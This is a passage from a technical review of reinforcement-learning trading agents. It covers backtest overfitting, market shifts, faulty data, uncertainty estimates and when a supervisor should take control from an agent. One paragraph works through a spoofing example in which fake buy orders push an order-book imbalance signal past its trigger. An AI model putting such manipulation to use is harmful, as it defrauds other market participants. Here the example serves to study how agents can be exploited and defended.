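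*Self-Inflated Fund Returns* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2025) found a similar loop among human investors, using daily data on US exchange-traded funds from 2019 to 2024. When investors put money into a fund, it buys more of the shares it already holds, which raises their prices and therefore the fund's return. Investors then responded to this self-made return by adding more money, almost as strongly as they responded to the rest of the fund's performance. This response accounted for about 2% of all daily flows, and 8–12% in the tenth of funds with the least liquid holdings. About half the price impact reversed within five to ten days.

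Unlike these investors, a firm knows exactly what its agent traded, so it can estimate the agent's price impact and subtract it from the prices the agent receives. This again depends on a good impact model.

### Picking the best of many backtests

Developers usually test several policies with different inputs, rewards and network sizes, then keep the one with the best backtest. That backtest can look excellent by chance even if every policy is worthless.

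Suppose a firm uses one year of data to test strategies that each have a true average return of zero and a volatility of 10% a year, and their results are independent. If the cash rate is zero, a strategy's measured Sharpe ratio is its return divided by 10%. Luck alone makes this ratio vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.

| Worthless strategies tested | Expected return of the best | Expected Sharpe ratio of the best | Chance that the best exceeds a Sharpe ratio of 2 |
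|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 25% | 2.5 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 32% | 3.2 | Almost 100% |

After 100 attempts, the firm can expect to find a strategy that appears to earn 25% a year, but that strategy's expected return the following year is still zero, before trading costs. More data helps, but slowly. With four years of data instead of one, the best of 100 strategies would still be expected to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.25 in testing.

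The firm can test the winning strategy on data that played no part in choosing it, but this works only once. If the firm dislikes the result, changes the strategy and tests it again on the same data, that data has played a part in the choice.

*What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes two statistical checks. The deflated Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's result with a threshold that rises with the number of strategies the firm tried and how much their results varied. To calculate the probability of backtest overfitting, the firm repeatedly divides the history into two halves, picks the best strategy in one half and checks its rank in the other. The probability is the share of divisions in which that strategy ranks below the median in the second half. For the worthless strategies above, it would be about 50%.

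Both checks need a full record of every attempt, which published work on language-model trading agents often doesn't provide. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) notes that one such agent, FinMem, chose its risk setting by the highest return in the test itself. Repeating the test five times, as FinMem's developers did, doesn't correct for that choice. By contrast, *VST* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents that search for trading signals, reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the best 20 of 852 portfolios and discloses that this selection inflates the figure. More basic details are often missing too. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Agentic Trading*, only 47 reported explicit trading costs and 50 reported training and test periods in a consistent time order.

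An RL agent can also test well by luck, because training involves random choices. Ardaiz, Budati and Habibnia (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution*, trained the same execution agent 100 times on bitcoin data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines those choices. In 11 runs, the agent never chose to sell in any of its 500 test episodes and waited for the simulator to force a sale at the deadline. A developer who trained the agent only once could easily miss this failure, and reporting only the best run would hide it.

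Ardaiz and colleagues also tried larger networks and groups of specialised agents. On average, every version cost more than selling in equal slices or selling everything at once. The test favoured those simple rules because prices did not respond to sales and late sales were penalised. It also used only 12 days of data, from January 2023. The result shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of training run, but not that simple rules would cost less in a live market.

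### When the market changes

Even a policy that was good in its training data may stop working because of distribution shift, a difference between that data and the conditions the agent now meets. Suppose a waiting sell order filled 80% of the time in training and earned 1 cent per share more than selling immediately. The other 20% of the time, the price fell and the agent earned 2 cents per share less. Waiting gained 0.4 cents per share on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2), so the agent learned to wait. If the market starts falling and only half the orders fill, waiting loses 0.5 cents per share on average, but the agent still waits because its network has not changed.

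In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between testing and live results. They backtested 32 methods on cryptocurrency data from 2025: 24 machine-learning methods that predict returns, six methods based on language models and two RL agents. They chose each method's settings on 2024 data and kept them fixed. They then ran 14 of the better performers in paper trading on a real exchange from 4 June to 21 September 2026, and ran a backtest over the same period for comparison.

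| Total return over the period | Median of eight machine-learning methods | MacroHFT (RL) | Holding bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, backtest | 36.0% | −10.1% | −7.6% |
| June–September 2026, backtest | −17.4% | 41.0% | 30.4% |
| June–September 2026, paper trading | −9.8% | 38.1% | 30.4% |

The results of the eight machine-learning methods changed more between 2025 and 2026 than between the backtest and the paper account, although the periods differ in length. The change between years appears in the backtest as well as in paper trading. Selection probably contributed to it, because Yu and colleagues had picked these eight methods partly for their strong results in 2025.

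The RL agent improved, so later results are not always worse. It could only buy and hold or stay out of the market, so a rising bitcoin price probably explains much of its gain. Yu and colleagues also used only one random seed for it, so it is unclear how much another training run would have differed.

Yu and colleagues traded real money for four weeks with four methods, none of which was an RL agent. The median return was −0.56%, while bitcoin rose 11.63%. Three of the four methods did worse than their own paper accounts over the same weeks, by up to 6.4 percentage points. They report that the average difference between intended and executed prices was nearly six times as large as in paper trading, although they give these differences in inconsistent units. The results show that paper accounts can miss costs that appear with real orders, but four methods over four weeks are too few to establish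 a typical loss.

Other studies suggest that the kind of change matters. In *When Valid Signals Fail* (2026), an RL agent received extra signals that a language model had extracted from text. The signals helped in stable conditions but hurt after macroeconomic shocks. The study used only five random seeds and a 120-day test, and every version of the agent earned less than holding an S&P 500 fund.

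*Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) examines a related problem in simulation, using policies that estimate volatility from the prices they observe. The test changes the volatility before trading begins. A policy trained on simulations with constant volatility did much worse after the change because its estimate still reflected the old conditions. Training with a small chance that volatility would change at each step greatly reduced this risk and barely affected performance in the original test. This training can only prepare an agent for the kinds of change its designers simulate, so a supervisor still needs a way to recognise unfamiliar conditions.

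### Late, wrong and misleading data

Even if the market behaves as it did in training, an agent can fail because the data it receives is inaccurate. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) calls this an observation gap. Suppose a data feed freezes for two seconds while the best bid falls from 100 to 98. The agent still sees 100, sends a market order and sells at 98. A frozen feed also looks like a calm market because no prices are moving, so the agent may trade more during the freeze if it learned to do so in calm markets.

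Data that arrives on time can still be wrong. If a live feed reports order sizes in shares but the training data used lots of 100, the order book looks to the agent 100 times as deep as it is, and a large market order looks harmless. *FinRL-X* (2026) describes software for developing and running trading strategies. The software uses one data format for historical and live data to reduce such mismatches.

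In the fastest markets, even a data feed that is working properly is slightly out of date. Noble and colleagues found that the quickest reactions to a change in the order book typically reached the exchange after about 29 microseconds. Roughly a quarter of events followed the previous one too closely to be reactions to it. Several firms may therefore act on the same signal at once, and the book can change before an agent's order arrives. The stronger the signal, the more competitors are likely to trade on it, so a simulator that fills every order overstates profit most for the trades that look most profitable.

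Other traders can also mislead an agent deliberately. Noble and colleagues measure the balance of orders at the best bid and ask as:

imbalance = (lots to buy − lots to sell) ÷ (lots to buy + lots to sell)

One of the strategies tested by Noble and colleagues buys when the order-book imbalance exceeds 0.85. The imbalance is the number of lots to buy minus the number to sell, divided by the total. Suppose there are three lots to buy at 100 and two to sell at 101, an imbalance of 0.2. A manipulator who is selling those two lots adds orders to buy 27 lots at 100, which raises the imbalance to 0.875. The strategy buys the two lots at 101, and the manipulator cancels the orders for the 27. Noble and colleagues didn't test this attack, but an RL policy that had learned to buy when the imbalance is high could react in the same way.

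The evidence for such attacks on learning agents comes mainly from simulations. Balch and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Wang and Wellman in which spoofing moved prices in a simulated market, but the traders, which formed beliefs about prices, were not RL agents. One possible defence is to train agents against an adversary. In *Algorithmic Trading and Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner (2021) trained a market maker against an adversary that controlled market conditions, and the resulting policies coped better when prices and executions behaved differently from training. However, this adversary changed how the market behaved and did not place false orders in the book.

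### Freezing, retraining or learning live

Once an agent is trading, its firm can leave the policy unchanged, retrain it periodically or let it keep learning from live trades.

A frozen policy is the easiest to supervise, because the policy now trading is the same one the firm tested. But it can't adapt, and an adversary who discovers how it reacts can use the same trick repeatedly. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed RL agents should keep learning, and cites the gap between simulation and reality as evidence that fixed policies aren't enough.

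How quickly a frozen policy becomes outdated depends on its task. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) tested neural-network policies that offset the risk of financial contracts, running each one without retraining in its original test year and every later year up to 2023. A measure of downside risk was favourable in 36 of 45 policy-year combinations and never significantly unfavourable. Rewards and overall variability depended more on the year. So some of what a policy learns can last for years, even if its total performance does not.

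Periodic retraining lets a firm update the policy offline and test it before use. In *Adaptive Alpha Weighting with PPO* (2025), for example, an agent trains on two years of data, trades for the following year in a backtest and then repeats the process with newer data. This schedule adapts slowly, because if conditions changed a month before retraining, the new conditions make up only about 4% of the training data. The two-year window also excludes older crises, so the agent may lose the ability to handle one. The outcome of each retraining also depends partly on chance. In the experiment by Ardaiz and colleagues, 11% of runs produced an agent that never traded, which is one reason firms need to approve a retrained model as if it were new.

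An agent that learns during live trading can adapt sooner, but it has to explore, which Rubtsov (2022) describes in *Reinforcement Learning* as occasionally making a random choice to see whether a less familiar action works better. Bad choices in a simulator lose no money. Ardaiz and colleagues' standard agent was still exploring about 88% of the time when training ended, and few firms could afford that much exploration with real orders.

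Even a little live exploration can be expensive. Suppose an agent is testing whether a different order type is better or worse than its usual one by $1 per order, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of $50. It needs about 10,000 trials to reduce the standard error to 50 cents. If it makes one decision a second and tries the alternative 1% of the time, it gets 234 trials in a trading day of six and a half hours, so the experiment takes about two months. The market may change in that time. If the alternative is $1 worse, the experiment costs $10,000.

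*OOM-RL* (2026) describes real trading losses, although its traders were language-model agents. The system did well in simulation, but when it began trading daily with real money, trading costs caused a large loss from its peak. Between July and September 2025, unrestricted experimentation with its models immediately hurt its relative performance again. There was no parallel system for comparison. A follow-up, *OOM-RL II* (2026), doesn't correct its statistical tests for the choice of periods.

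Live learning also makes the other failures in this section harder to contain. An agent may learn from its own price impact or from a corrupted feed, and a manipulator may be able to teach it a false pattern. The firm can limit its losses by letting the agent experiment only with small orders. But small orders barely move the price, so the agent learns little from them about the impact of large ones.

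## Measuring how uncertain the agent is

A supervisor needs a number that rises when an agent faces conditions it may not handle well, ideally before the agent sends an order. The agent's ordinary output doesn't provide this. An execution policy may give a market order a probability of 99% in a familiar state, because selling at once worked well there in training, and the same probability in a state unlike anything in its training, because the network produces an output for any state. Researchers therefore estimate uncertainty separately, by comparing several networks, predicting a range of results, measuring how unusual the current data is, or using the agent's past errors.

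### Randomness and lack of knowledge

Suppose a market-making agent has traded through 500 interest-rate announcements and learned that prices jump afterwards but are equally likely to rise or fall. Its uncertainty about the direction is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness that more data would not remove. If the exchange then changes the smallest allowed price step overnight to one the agent has never traded with, the agent also faces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with relevant data.

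*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) argues that a trading strategy should reduce its exposure when randomness is high and abstain when its model is outside the range of its training data. If volatility is four times its usual level at an announcement, holding 2.5 lots instead of 10 keeps the typical gain or loss the same. Calling a human trader would not help, because the trader can't predict the outcome either. If the exchange changes the price step, an agent with a smaller position would still be following a policy that may be wrong, whereas a trader can read the exchange's notice and adapt.

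*Why Keep Your Doubts to Yourself?* (2026) supports this distinction with an experiment in which image-processing models passed uncertain cases to one another. Accuracy fell and costs rose when the models also passed on some of the aleatoric uncertainty, which the recipient could not reduce.

RL researchers also use different training methods for the two problems. Spooner used the adversary described earlier to prepare agents for errors in the market model, and a constraint on downside risk to handle randomness. In live trading, the two problems are harder to tell apart. Sanderink cites research showing that estimators rarely separate them cleanly, especially when the inputs have shifted.

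### Disagreement among networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. In RL, each can be a value network, which estimates the total future reward of an action. Training brings the networks' estimates closer together where data is plentiful, but they can differ widely where it is scarce.

| | Five networks' estimates for one action | Mean | Standard deviation |
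|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar state | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.16 |
| Unfamiliar state | 6.0, −3.0, 2.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.45 |

An agent that uses only the mean treats the two states alike. The standard deviation distinguishes them:

standard deviation = √[sum of (estimate − mean)² ÷ (K − 1)]

K is the number of networks. The squared differences add up to 0.10 in the familiar state and 47.5 in the unfamiliar one. A cautious agent could subtract the standard deviation from the mean, which gives 1.84 and −1.45. If doing nothing is worth 0, the agent would trade in the first state and do nothing in the second.

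The main drawback is the amount of computing required. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), an engineering study, notes that a firm must train and store K networks and run them all for every prediction. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with one network. The program runs the network several times, switching off a random selection of its neurons each time, and measures the variance of the predictions. This saves training and storage, but the repeated runs still take time.

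The most serious weakness is that the networks can agree on a wrong answer. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found ensembles whose members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They kept agreeing on data that differed from their training data, even as their errors grew. A trading agent faces a similar risk if all its networks learn from replayed prices, which don't react to its orders, because every network may then rate a very large order as harmless.

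Adding networks to an ensemble doesn't necessarily improve its measure of uncertainty. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) put networks into groups and measured disagreement between the groups' average predictions. Larger groups disagreed less and were worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Averaging partly explains this. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 3.45 and independent errors, the averages of groups of ten have a standard deviation of only about 1.09, even though the networks themselves haven't changed.

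### Predicting a range of results

An ordinary value network predicts an average. Distributional RL trains a network to predict the whole range of future rewards, often as a set of quantiles. The 10% quantile, for example, is the value that results should fall below 10% of the time. For a quantile τ, training minimises this penalty:

- τ × (result − estimate), if the result is above the estimate
- (1 − τ) × (estimate − result), if the result is below it

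With τ at 0.1, the loss function penalizes a result below the estimate nine times as heavily, per unit of error, as a result above it. The average penalty is lowest when about 10% of results fall below the estimate. In RL, the result is the immediate reward plus the discounted range that the network predicts for the next state.

Suppose a network predicts the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles. In a calm market it might predict 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and in a volatile one −8, 0, 3, 6 and 9. Both sets average 2, but a risk-averse agent could score an action by its two lowest quantiles, which average 1.25 in the calm market and −4 in the volatile one.

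This method takes little extra computation because it only adds some outputs to a single network. But it mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty. In an unfamiliar state, the network still predicts a range, which may be narrow and wrong. The method is therefore more useful for sizing positions than for deciding when the agent should stop.

### Distance from familiar data

Another approach ignores the agent's predictions and asks how unusual the market is. The turbulence index does this for share prices. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading*, a paper that dates from 2020, took the index from earlier work by Kritzman and Li:

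turbulence = (y − μ) Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)′

In this formula, y is the list of current returns and μ is the list of their historical averages. The matrix Σ records how much each share usually varies and how closely the shares move together. The prime mark turns a row of numbers into a column. The index is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the returns are from their average after allowing for their usual variation and correlation.

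If two shares have an average return of zero, a daily standard deviation of 1% and a correlation of 0.9, the index is about 4 when both fall by 2%. It rises to 80 when one gains 2% and the other loses 2%, because these shares rarely move in opposite directions. The index takes very little computation, with fewer than 1,000 multiplications per update for 30 shares once the program has inverted Σ.

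When the turbulence index exceeds a threshold, Yang and colleagues' agent stops buying and sells all its shares. It resumes trading when the index falls back below the threshold. In later work, the software library *FinRL* (2020) describes an agent that sells gradually, while *FinRL* (2021) describes one that simply halts. *A Novel Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Automated Stock Trading System* (2022) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of past turbulence values.

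Yang and colleagues tested their system on the 30 shares in the Dow Jones index from January 2016 to May 2020. Each quarter, it traded with whichever of three RL agents had the best recent Sharpe ratio. The system returned 70.4% and the index 38.6%. Its maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, was 9.7%, compared with 37.1% for the index. Yang and colleagues credit the turbulence rule with helping the agents survive the crash of March 2020.

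This is weak evidence for the rule, because they did not report results for the system without it. They also assumed that the agent could sell everything at the closing price without moving the market, which is least realistic during a crash. *FinRL-Meta* (2022) repeated the strategy on data from July 2020 to March 2022 and again found that it beat the individual agents, but that period began after the crash. In a four-year cryptocurrency backtest, *An Ensemble Method of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Cryptocurrency Trading* (2023) found that a FinRL model had the lowest drawdown and volatility, while a competing method beat its annualised return by 47%. Neither study isolated the effect of the turbulence rule.

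The index does not distinguish price rises from falls, although Yang and colleagues justify selling "because all stock prices will fall". If average returns are close to zero, a sudden recovery scores as high as an equally large crash, so the rule could sell just as prices begin to recover. The index also rises only after prices have moved, so a frozen data feed would produce a score close to zero.

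#### Learning what is familiar

A neural network can measure how unfamiliar a state is using many inputs besides share returns. One such network, an autoencoder, compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the input from them. It usually does this well for data similar to its training data and badly for unusual data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the state is unfamiliar. This method requires only one extra network, but it can flag inputs that are unusual yet irrelevant to the trade.

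In *Trading Confidence*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) address this problem by weighting each input's error by its importance to a price forecast. In one version they multiply the two, so an error of 0.5 counts as 0.4 for an input with an importance of 0.8, but only 0.05 for one with an importance of 0.1.

### Error bands from past mistakes

Conformal prediction turns an agent's past errors into an error band around its next prediction. Suppose an agent predicts the cost of executing orders, and the firm has recorded 99 past predictions that it did not use for training. For a 90% band, the program sorts the sizes of the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 4 cents and the next prediction is 2 cents, the band runs from −2 to 6 cents. In the notation of *ARTEMIS* (2026), a paper on modelling markets:

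band = prediction ± q, where q is the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of n past errors

Here α is the allowed error rate, 10% in this example. Keeping and sorting past errors takes very little memory and computation, and the method works with any kind of network. On average, the band contains the true result at least 90% of the time if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

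The basic band is 4 cents either side in every state, so a supervisor can't use it to see when the agent is unsure. In Sanderink's earlier study of share rankings, *When Alpha Breaks* (2026), bands of this kind with a 90% target covered 98.2% of results for the shares with the lowest estimated uncertainty, but only 78.0% for those with the highest.

The solution is to divide each past error by an uncertainty estimate before sorting, then multiply the chosen value by the current estimate. With a chosen value of 2, the band in the ensemble example is ±0.3 in the familiar state and ±6.9 in the unfamiliar one. In *When Alpha Breaks*, this method kept coverage between 89.6% and 90.4% across three uncertainty groups. Sanderink's later paper reports a wider gap of 4.4 percentage points for a version that a firm could deploy.

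#### When the calibration fails

Market data isn't exchangeable, because volatile days tend to follow one another and conditions change. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) tested bands updated with recent data. The bands were meant to cover 95% of returns but covered only 80% of the S&P 500's returns between February and April 2020, so misses were four times as common as intended. GARCH-t, an older statistical model of changing volatility, covered 94.55%, but no method did consistently best across the study's crisis tests.

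*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes giving recent errors more weight, which helps the band adapt to gradual change, but it can't adapt to a sudden change until new errors arrive. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves that when data can shift in unknown ways, no method can control the error rate of every individual prediction unless it makes assumptions about the shift or produces bands too wide to be informative. A method can still control the average error rate, but a band that is always right on 200 calm days and right half the time on 50 turbulent days is still right 90% of the time on average.

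The guarantee may also not cover the errors that matter most to a trading firm. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) points out that an ordinary two-sided band offers no separate guarantee for losses. With a 95% band, every outcome outside the band could be a loss larger than predicted. If the band becomes very wide, it may no longer help with decisions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues that a system then needs a reliable way to abstain.

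### What trading studies have measured

In *FineFT*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest RL test of handing over control in unfamiliar markets. They trained several value networks and divided past markets into types, such as rising and falling. For each type, they kept the most profitable network and trained a variational autoencoder, which outputs probabilities, to recognise similar data. During trading, the system uses the network whose market type best matches recent data. If even the best match is poor, a fixed rule takes over. The rule opens no new positions and closes the current one if its drawdown exceeds 5%.

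Qin and colleagues tested the system on six months of cryptocurrency futures data with fivefold leverage, which magnifies gains and losses. Their comparison also included a distributional agent and an ensemble that had no such fallback.

| Return (maximum drawdown) | BNB | Bitcoin | DOT | Ether |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | −64.8% (72.9%) | 25.1% (59.3%) | −65.7% (73.8%) | −46.0% (63.0%) |
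| Distributional agent | −68.9% (73.3%) | 2.8% (51.2%) | −4.5% (4.7%) | −5.9% (6.1%) |
| FineFT | 83.7% (15.5%) | 76.9% (23.5%) | 18.4% (21.9%) | 39.1% (17.0%) |

On BNB, the ensemble's results match those of an ordinary RL agent on all six measures in the study, probably because both held the same position throughout. The distributional agent had small drawdowns on DOT and Ether but lost more than two thirds of its money on BNB. It had smaller drawdowns than FineFT in two of the four markets, although Qin and colleagues write that FineFT had the lowest risk in all four.

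FineFT earned less on bitcoin when it ran without the familiarity check. This is better evidence than the turbulence studies provide, because it isolates the handover. However, the cautious rule was in control most of the time, and its share grew as the test moved further from the training period. Some of the reduction in risk may therefore come from trading less. A version that handed over equally often but at random times would show how much the check itself contributes.

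Li and colleagues instead gave an RL agent three uncertainty estimates as extra inputs and let it learn how to respond. In tests on five US share indices during four recessions, it returned 21.67% on average, compared with 3.23% for the same type of agent without the estimates. But the extra inputs often led the agent to take more risk, and its maximum drawdown was deeper in at least nine of the 17 tests. On the Nasdaq index in the 2007–2009 recession, it gained 41.44% with a drawdown of 22.46%, while the ordinary agent lost 0.34% with a drawdown of 0.60%.

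One of those inputs, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, also included a forecast of price direction. Li and colleagues calculated four trend indicators from a network's price forecasts and set the signal to 1 if at least three pointed up, −1 if at least three pointed down, and 0 otherwise. This information about direction could explain some of the extra profit.

The estimates also slowed the agent down. A full decision took 1.329 milliseconds, about seven times as long as the policy alone and more than 40 times as long as the fastest reactions in the US share data described earlier. Li and colleagues consider this fast enough for trading within the day but not for the fastest high-frequency trading. Bacoyannis and colleagues had warned that added complexity can make an agent too slow to deploy.

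Shrinking positions when uncertainty is high can also weaken the best trades. Sanderink studied a program, not an RL agent, that ranks up to 100 AI-related US shares and bets on those ranked highest and lowest. A second model predicted the size of the program's ranking errors. Estimated uncertainty was highest for the most extreme rankings (a correlation of 0.616), partly because a share ranked first can drop more places than one ranked in the middle. Reducing every position in proportion to its uncertainty would therefore have weakened the strategy's strongest bets. Sanderink instead cut only the most uncertain 15% of positions, by 30% each.

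Sanderink's full system also sized positions by volatility and stopped trading when recent rankings had performed badly, which happened on 47% of days. In a historical simulation, these controls did far more harm than good, lowering the Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.88 while reducing the maximum drawdown in crises only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

The right amount of caution also depends on the market. In *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained market-making agents to allow for errors in their market model. An agent's behaviour depended much more on how cautiously it responded to bad scenarios than on how much uncertainty it allowed for. Caution helped in liquid markets, but too much could reduce profits in illiquid ones because fewer of the agent's orders traded.

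### Warnings that come after the losses

Some market changes don't appear in an agent's inputs. In the earlier example of an agent that waits to sell, the share of its orders that filled dropped from 80% to 50%. If the order book looks the same as before, the ensemble's estimates and the autoencoder's reconstruction error will also be the same.

Sanderink proves that this limit applies to any signal that a fixed model calculates from its inputs alone. If a detector has to tell the old conditions from the new ones, and both are equally likely, then:

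highest possible accuracy = ½ × (1 + δ)

Here δ measures how much the distribution of inputs has changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. If δ is 0.2, the best detector is right 60% of the time. If only the link between inputs and results has changed, δ is 0 and no detector can do better than guessing.

In an experiment with 10,000 images, Sanderink scored detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that combined the uncertainty estimates for individual images scored 0.955 when the images were visibly corrupted, but exactly 0.5 when only their labels had changed. In the share-ranking study, the same approach scored about 0.55 at identifying days when the rankings failed, and a rule based on expected market volatility scored 0.45. A signal that included the rankings' actual results scored 0.72.

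However, results take time to arrive. The program forecast returns over 20 trading days, so the main signal could not detect a failure until at least 20 days after the first bad ranking. A faster signal based on partial results gave warning a median of 25 trading days earlier than a slow average of completed results, but it still could not give warning before some results had arrived.

An execution agent receives feedback much sooner. If 80% of its orders normally fill, 20 orders should produce about 16 fills, with a standard deviation of 1.8. At the new rate of 50%, about ten would fill, a drop unlikely to occur by chance. A supervisor could detect the change after roughly 20 orders, but the agent would have sent those orders under a policy that loses money on average. The firm can limit that loss by keeping each order small, which requires no estimate of uncertainty.

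## When to hand over control and what the supervisor should do

To decide when to take control from an agent, the supervisor needs more than an uncertainty estimate and must also weigh the harm of stepping in too late against the harm of stepping in needlessly. A late handover lets a failing agent keep trading, while a needless one interrupts an agent that was working well and leaves someone else to deal with its orders and inventory.

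### Calculating the threshold

Suppose a supervising program checks an agent at regular intervals and estimates the probability p that the agent is not competent in the current conditions. If the agent continues, it earns g on average when it is competent and loses L when it isn't. A handover costs c in either case, for example because the fallback trades at worse prices.

- Average result of continuing: (1 − p) × g − p × L
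- Average result of handing over: −c

Handing over is better when:

p > (g + c) ÷ (g + L)

If g is $20, L is $5,000 and c is $400, the threshold is 420 ÷ 5,020, or about 8.4%. At a probability of 5%, the supervisor should leave the agent in control, because continuing loses $231 on average, which is less than the $400 cost of a handover.

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4% |
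| The agent normally earns $200 instead of $20 | 11.5% |
| A handover costs $40 instead of $400 | 1.2% |
| A handover costs $2,000 | 40% |
| A failing agent loses $50,000 instead of $5,000 | 0.8% |

When to hand over control depends mainly on how the cost of a handover compares with the loss it prevents. The agent's normal profit has little effect. If a firm builds a fallback that costs less to use, it can hand over control much earlier.

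L is the loss from bad trading until the supervisor can act again, whether that is one second or ten minutes later. Because the rule compares averages, a firm that a single loss could ruin should set L above the amount of money at stake.

The firm has to use past cases to convert the networks' disagreement into p, the probability that the agent will fail. Suppose five networks disagree with a standard deviation of 3.45. If the agent failed in 90 of 1,000 earlier intervals with a similar level of disagreement, p is about 9%. But failures are rare, so a firm may have only a few to count, which makes p hard to estimate.

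### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent gets into trouble in one interval in 10,000. A detector raises an alarm in 95% of those intervals, and in 1% of the intervals when nothing is wrong. In a million intervals, it produces these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in trouble | 95 | 5 |
| Agent competent | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct. That is far below the 8.4% threshold, so the supervisor should not hand over control on this alarm alone. Handing over on every alarm would save $4,600 (L − c) on each correct one, about $437,000 in total, but lose $420 (g + c) on each of the 9,999 false ones, about $4.2 million in total. It would break even if the detector's false alarm rate were about 0.1%.

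With one check a second, a trading day of six and a half hours would produce about 234 false alarms and two correct ones. A person who had to judge every alarm would probably develop alert fatigue.

The same alarm is more likely to be right when trouble is more common. If trouble occurs in one interval in 100 just after an interest-rate announcement, the alarm is right 49% of the time. A supervisor can therefore use a stricter setting around scheduled events that raise the risk.

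### Combining signals

A second signal can make a handover worthwhile. In the example, the odds of trouble start at 1 to 9,999, and one alarm multiplies them by 95 (the 95% detection rate divided by the 1% false alarm rate). If a second detector is equally good and its errors are independent of the first one's, its alarm multiplies the odds by 95 again. They become 9,025 to 9,999, a 47% chance of trouble. Requiring both alarms means a few more misses, because both detectors fire in only about 90% of troubled intervals.

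Errors are rarely independent, though. If the second detector also fires in 30% of the first one's false alarms, the joint false alarm rate is 0.3% and only about 3% of joint alarms are correct, which is again below the threshold. Disagreement among networks and an autoencoder's reconstruction error could easily give false alarms together, since one odd input value can raise both. A better pair would combine a measure of the inputs with a measure of results, such as the share of the agent's orders that fill.

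The supervisor could also wait for the same alarm to persist over several intervals. This filters out brief false alarms, but waiting for three alarms in a row lets a failing agent trade for two more intervals and lose another $10,000. Some triggers need no confirmation. If the agent's data feed has stopped, checking with a network that uses the same feed is useless.

### Responses short of a handover

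An alarm that is too weak to justify a handover may still justify a smaller response, such as halving the agent's orders, which halves both its normal profit and its loss when it fails. Halving gives up $10 if the agent is competent and saves $2,500 if it isn't, so it is worthwhile when p, the probability that the agent isn't competent, is above 10 ÷ 2,510, or 0.4%. The alarm that was right only 0.94% of the time exceeds this threshold.

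| Probability that the agent is not competent | Best of the three responses |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Trade at full size |
| 0.4% to 16.3% | Halve the orders |
| Above 16.3% | Hand over |

The threshold for a full handover has risen from 8.4% to 16.3% because the supervisor now compares handing over with a less dangerous alternative. By the same arithmetic, cutting the orders by more than half would be better still, until they became so small that the agent risked missing its deadline. The example leaves out the cost of that risk.

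Besides limiting order size, a supervisor can make a market maker quote wider spreads, or let an agent close positions but not open new ones. Sanderink's share-ranking system used a mild restriction, trimming only its most uncertain positions.

### Choosing a fallback

After a handover, a person or a program still has to manage the agent's waiting orders and inventory. Suppose a market-making agent holds 40 lots when the price is 100, and has orders waiting to buy ten lots at 99 and sell ten at 101. Over the next minute, the price either falls or rises steadily by 2.

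| Fallback | Result if the price falls | Result if the price rises |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the position and leave the orders in place | −90 | +70 |
| Cancel the orders and hold the position | −80 | +80 |
| Hedge with a related contract | −22 | +10 |
| Sell all 40 lots at once | −24 | −24 |
| Follow a fixed rule: sell ten lots every 15 seconds | −38 | +22 |

For these figures, the related contract is assumed to move 80% as far as the price and to cost 6 to trade. Selling everything at once costs 0.6 per lot, and selling gradually costs 0.2.

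Cancelling the waiting orders beats leaving them in place by 10 in both cases, because orders left in place trade just before the price moves further against them. But cancelling leaves the 40-lot position unchanged. It also removes the sell orders that would have reduced that position, and the market maker loses its places in the queue.

Hedging means taking a second position that should gain when the first one loses. It reduces risk quickly without selling the original lots, but the two prices may stop moving together, and someone must later close both positions. Hedging also requires an accurate inventory. If the agent's records show 40 lots when it holds none, an 80% hedge creates new risk equivalent to 32 lots.

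Selling at once gives the most certain result, but also the worst one if the price rises. The assumed cost of 0.6 a lot also depends on the market having enough buyers. If buyers have disappeared, the sale could do more damage than the agent would have done.

A fixed rule is easy to test and explain, and it keeps a client's order moving towards its deadline. But if it trades the order in regular slices, other traders can recognise them and trade ahead of them. The rule may also need the same price data as the agent.

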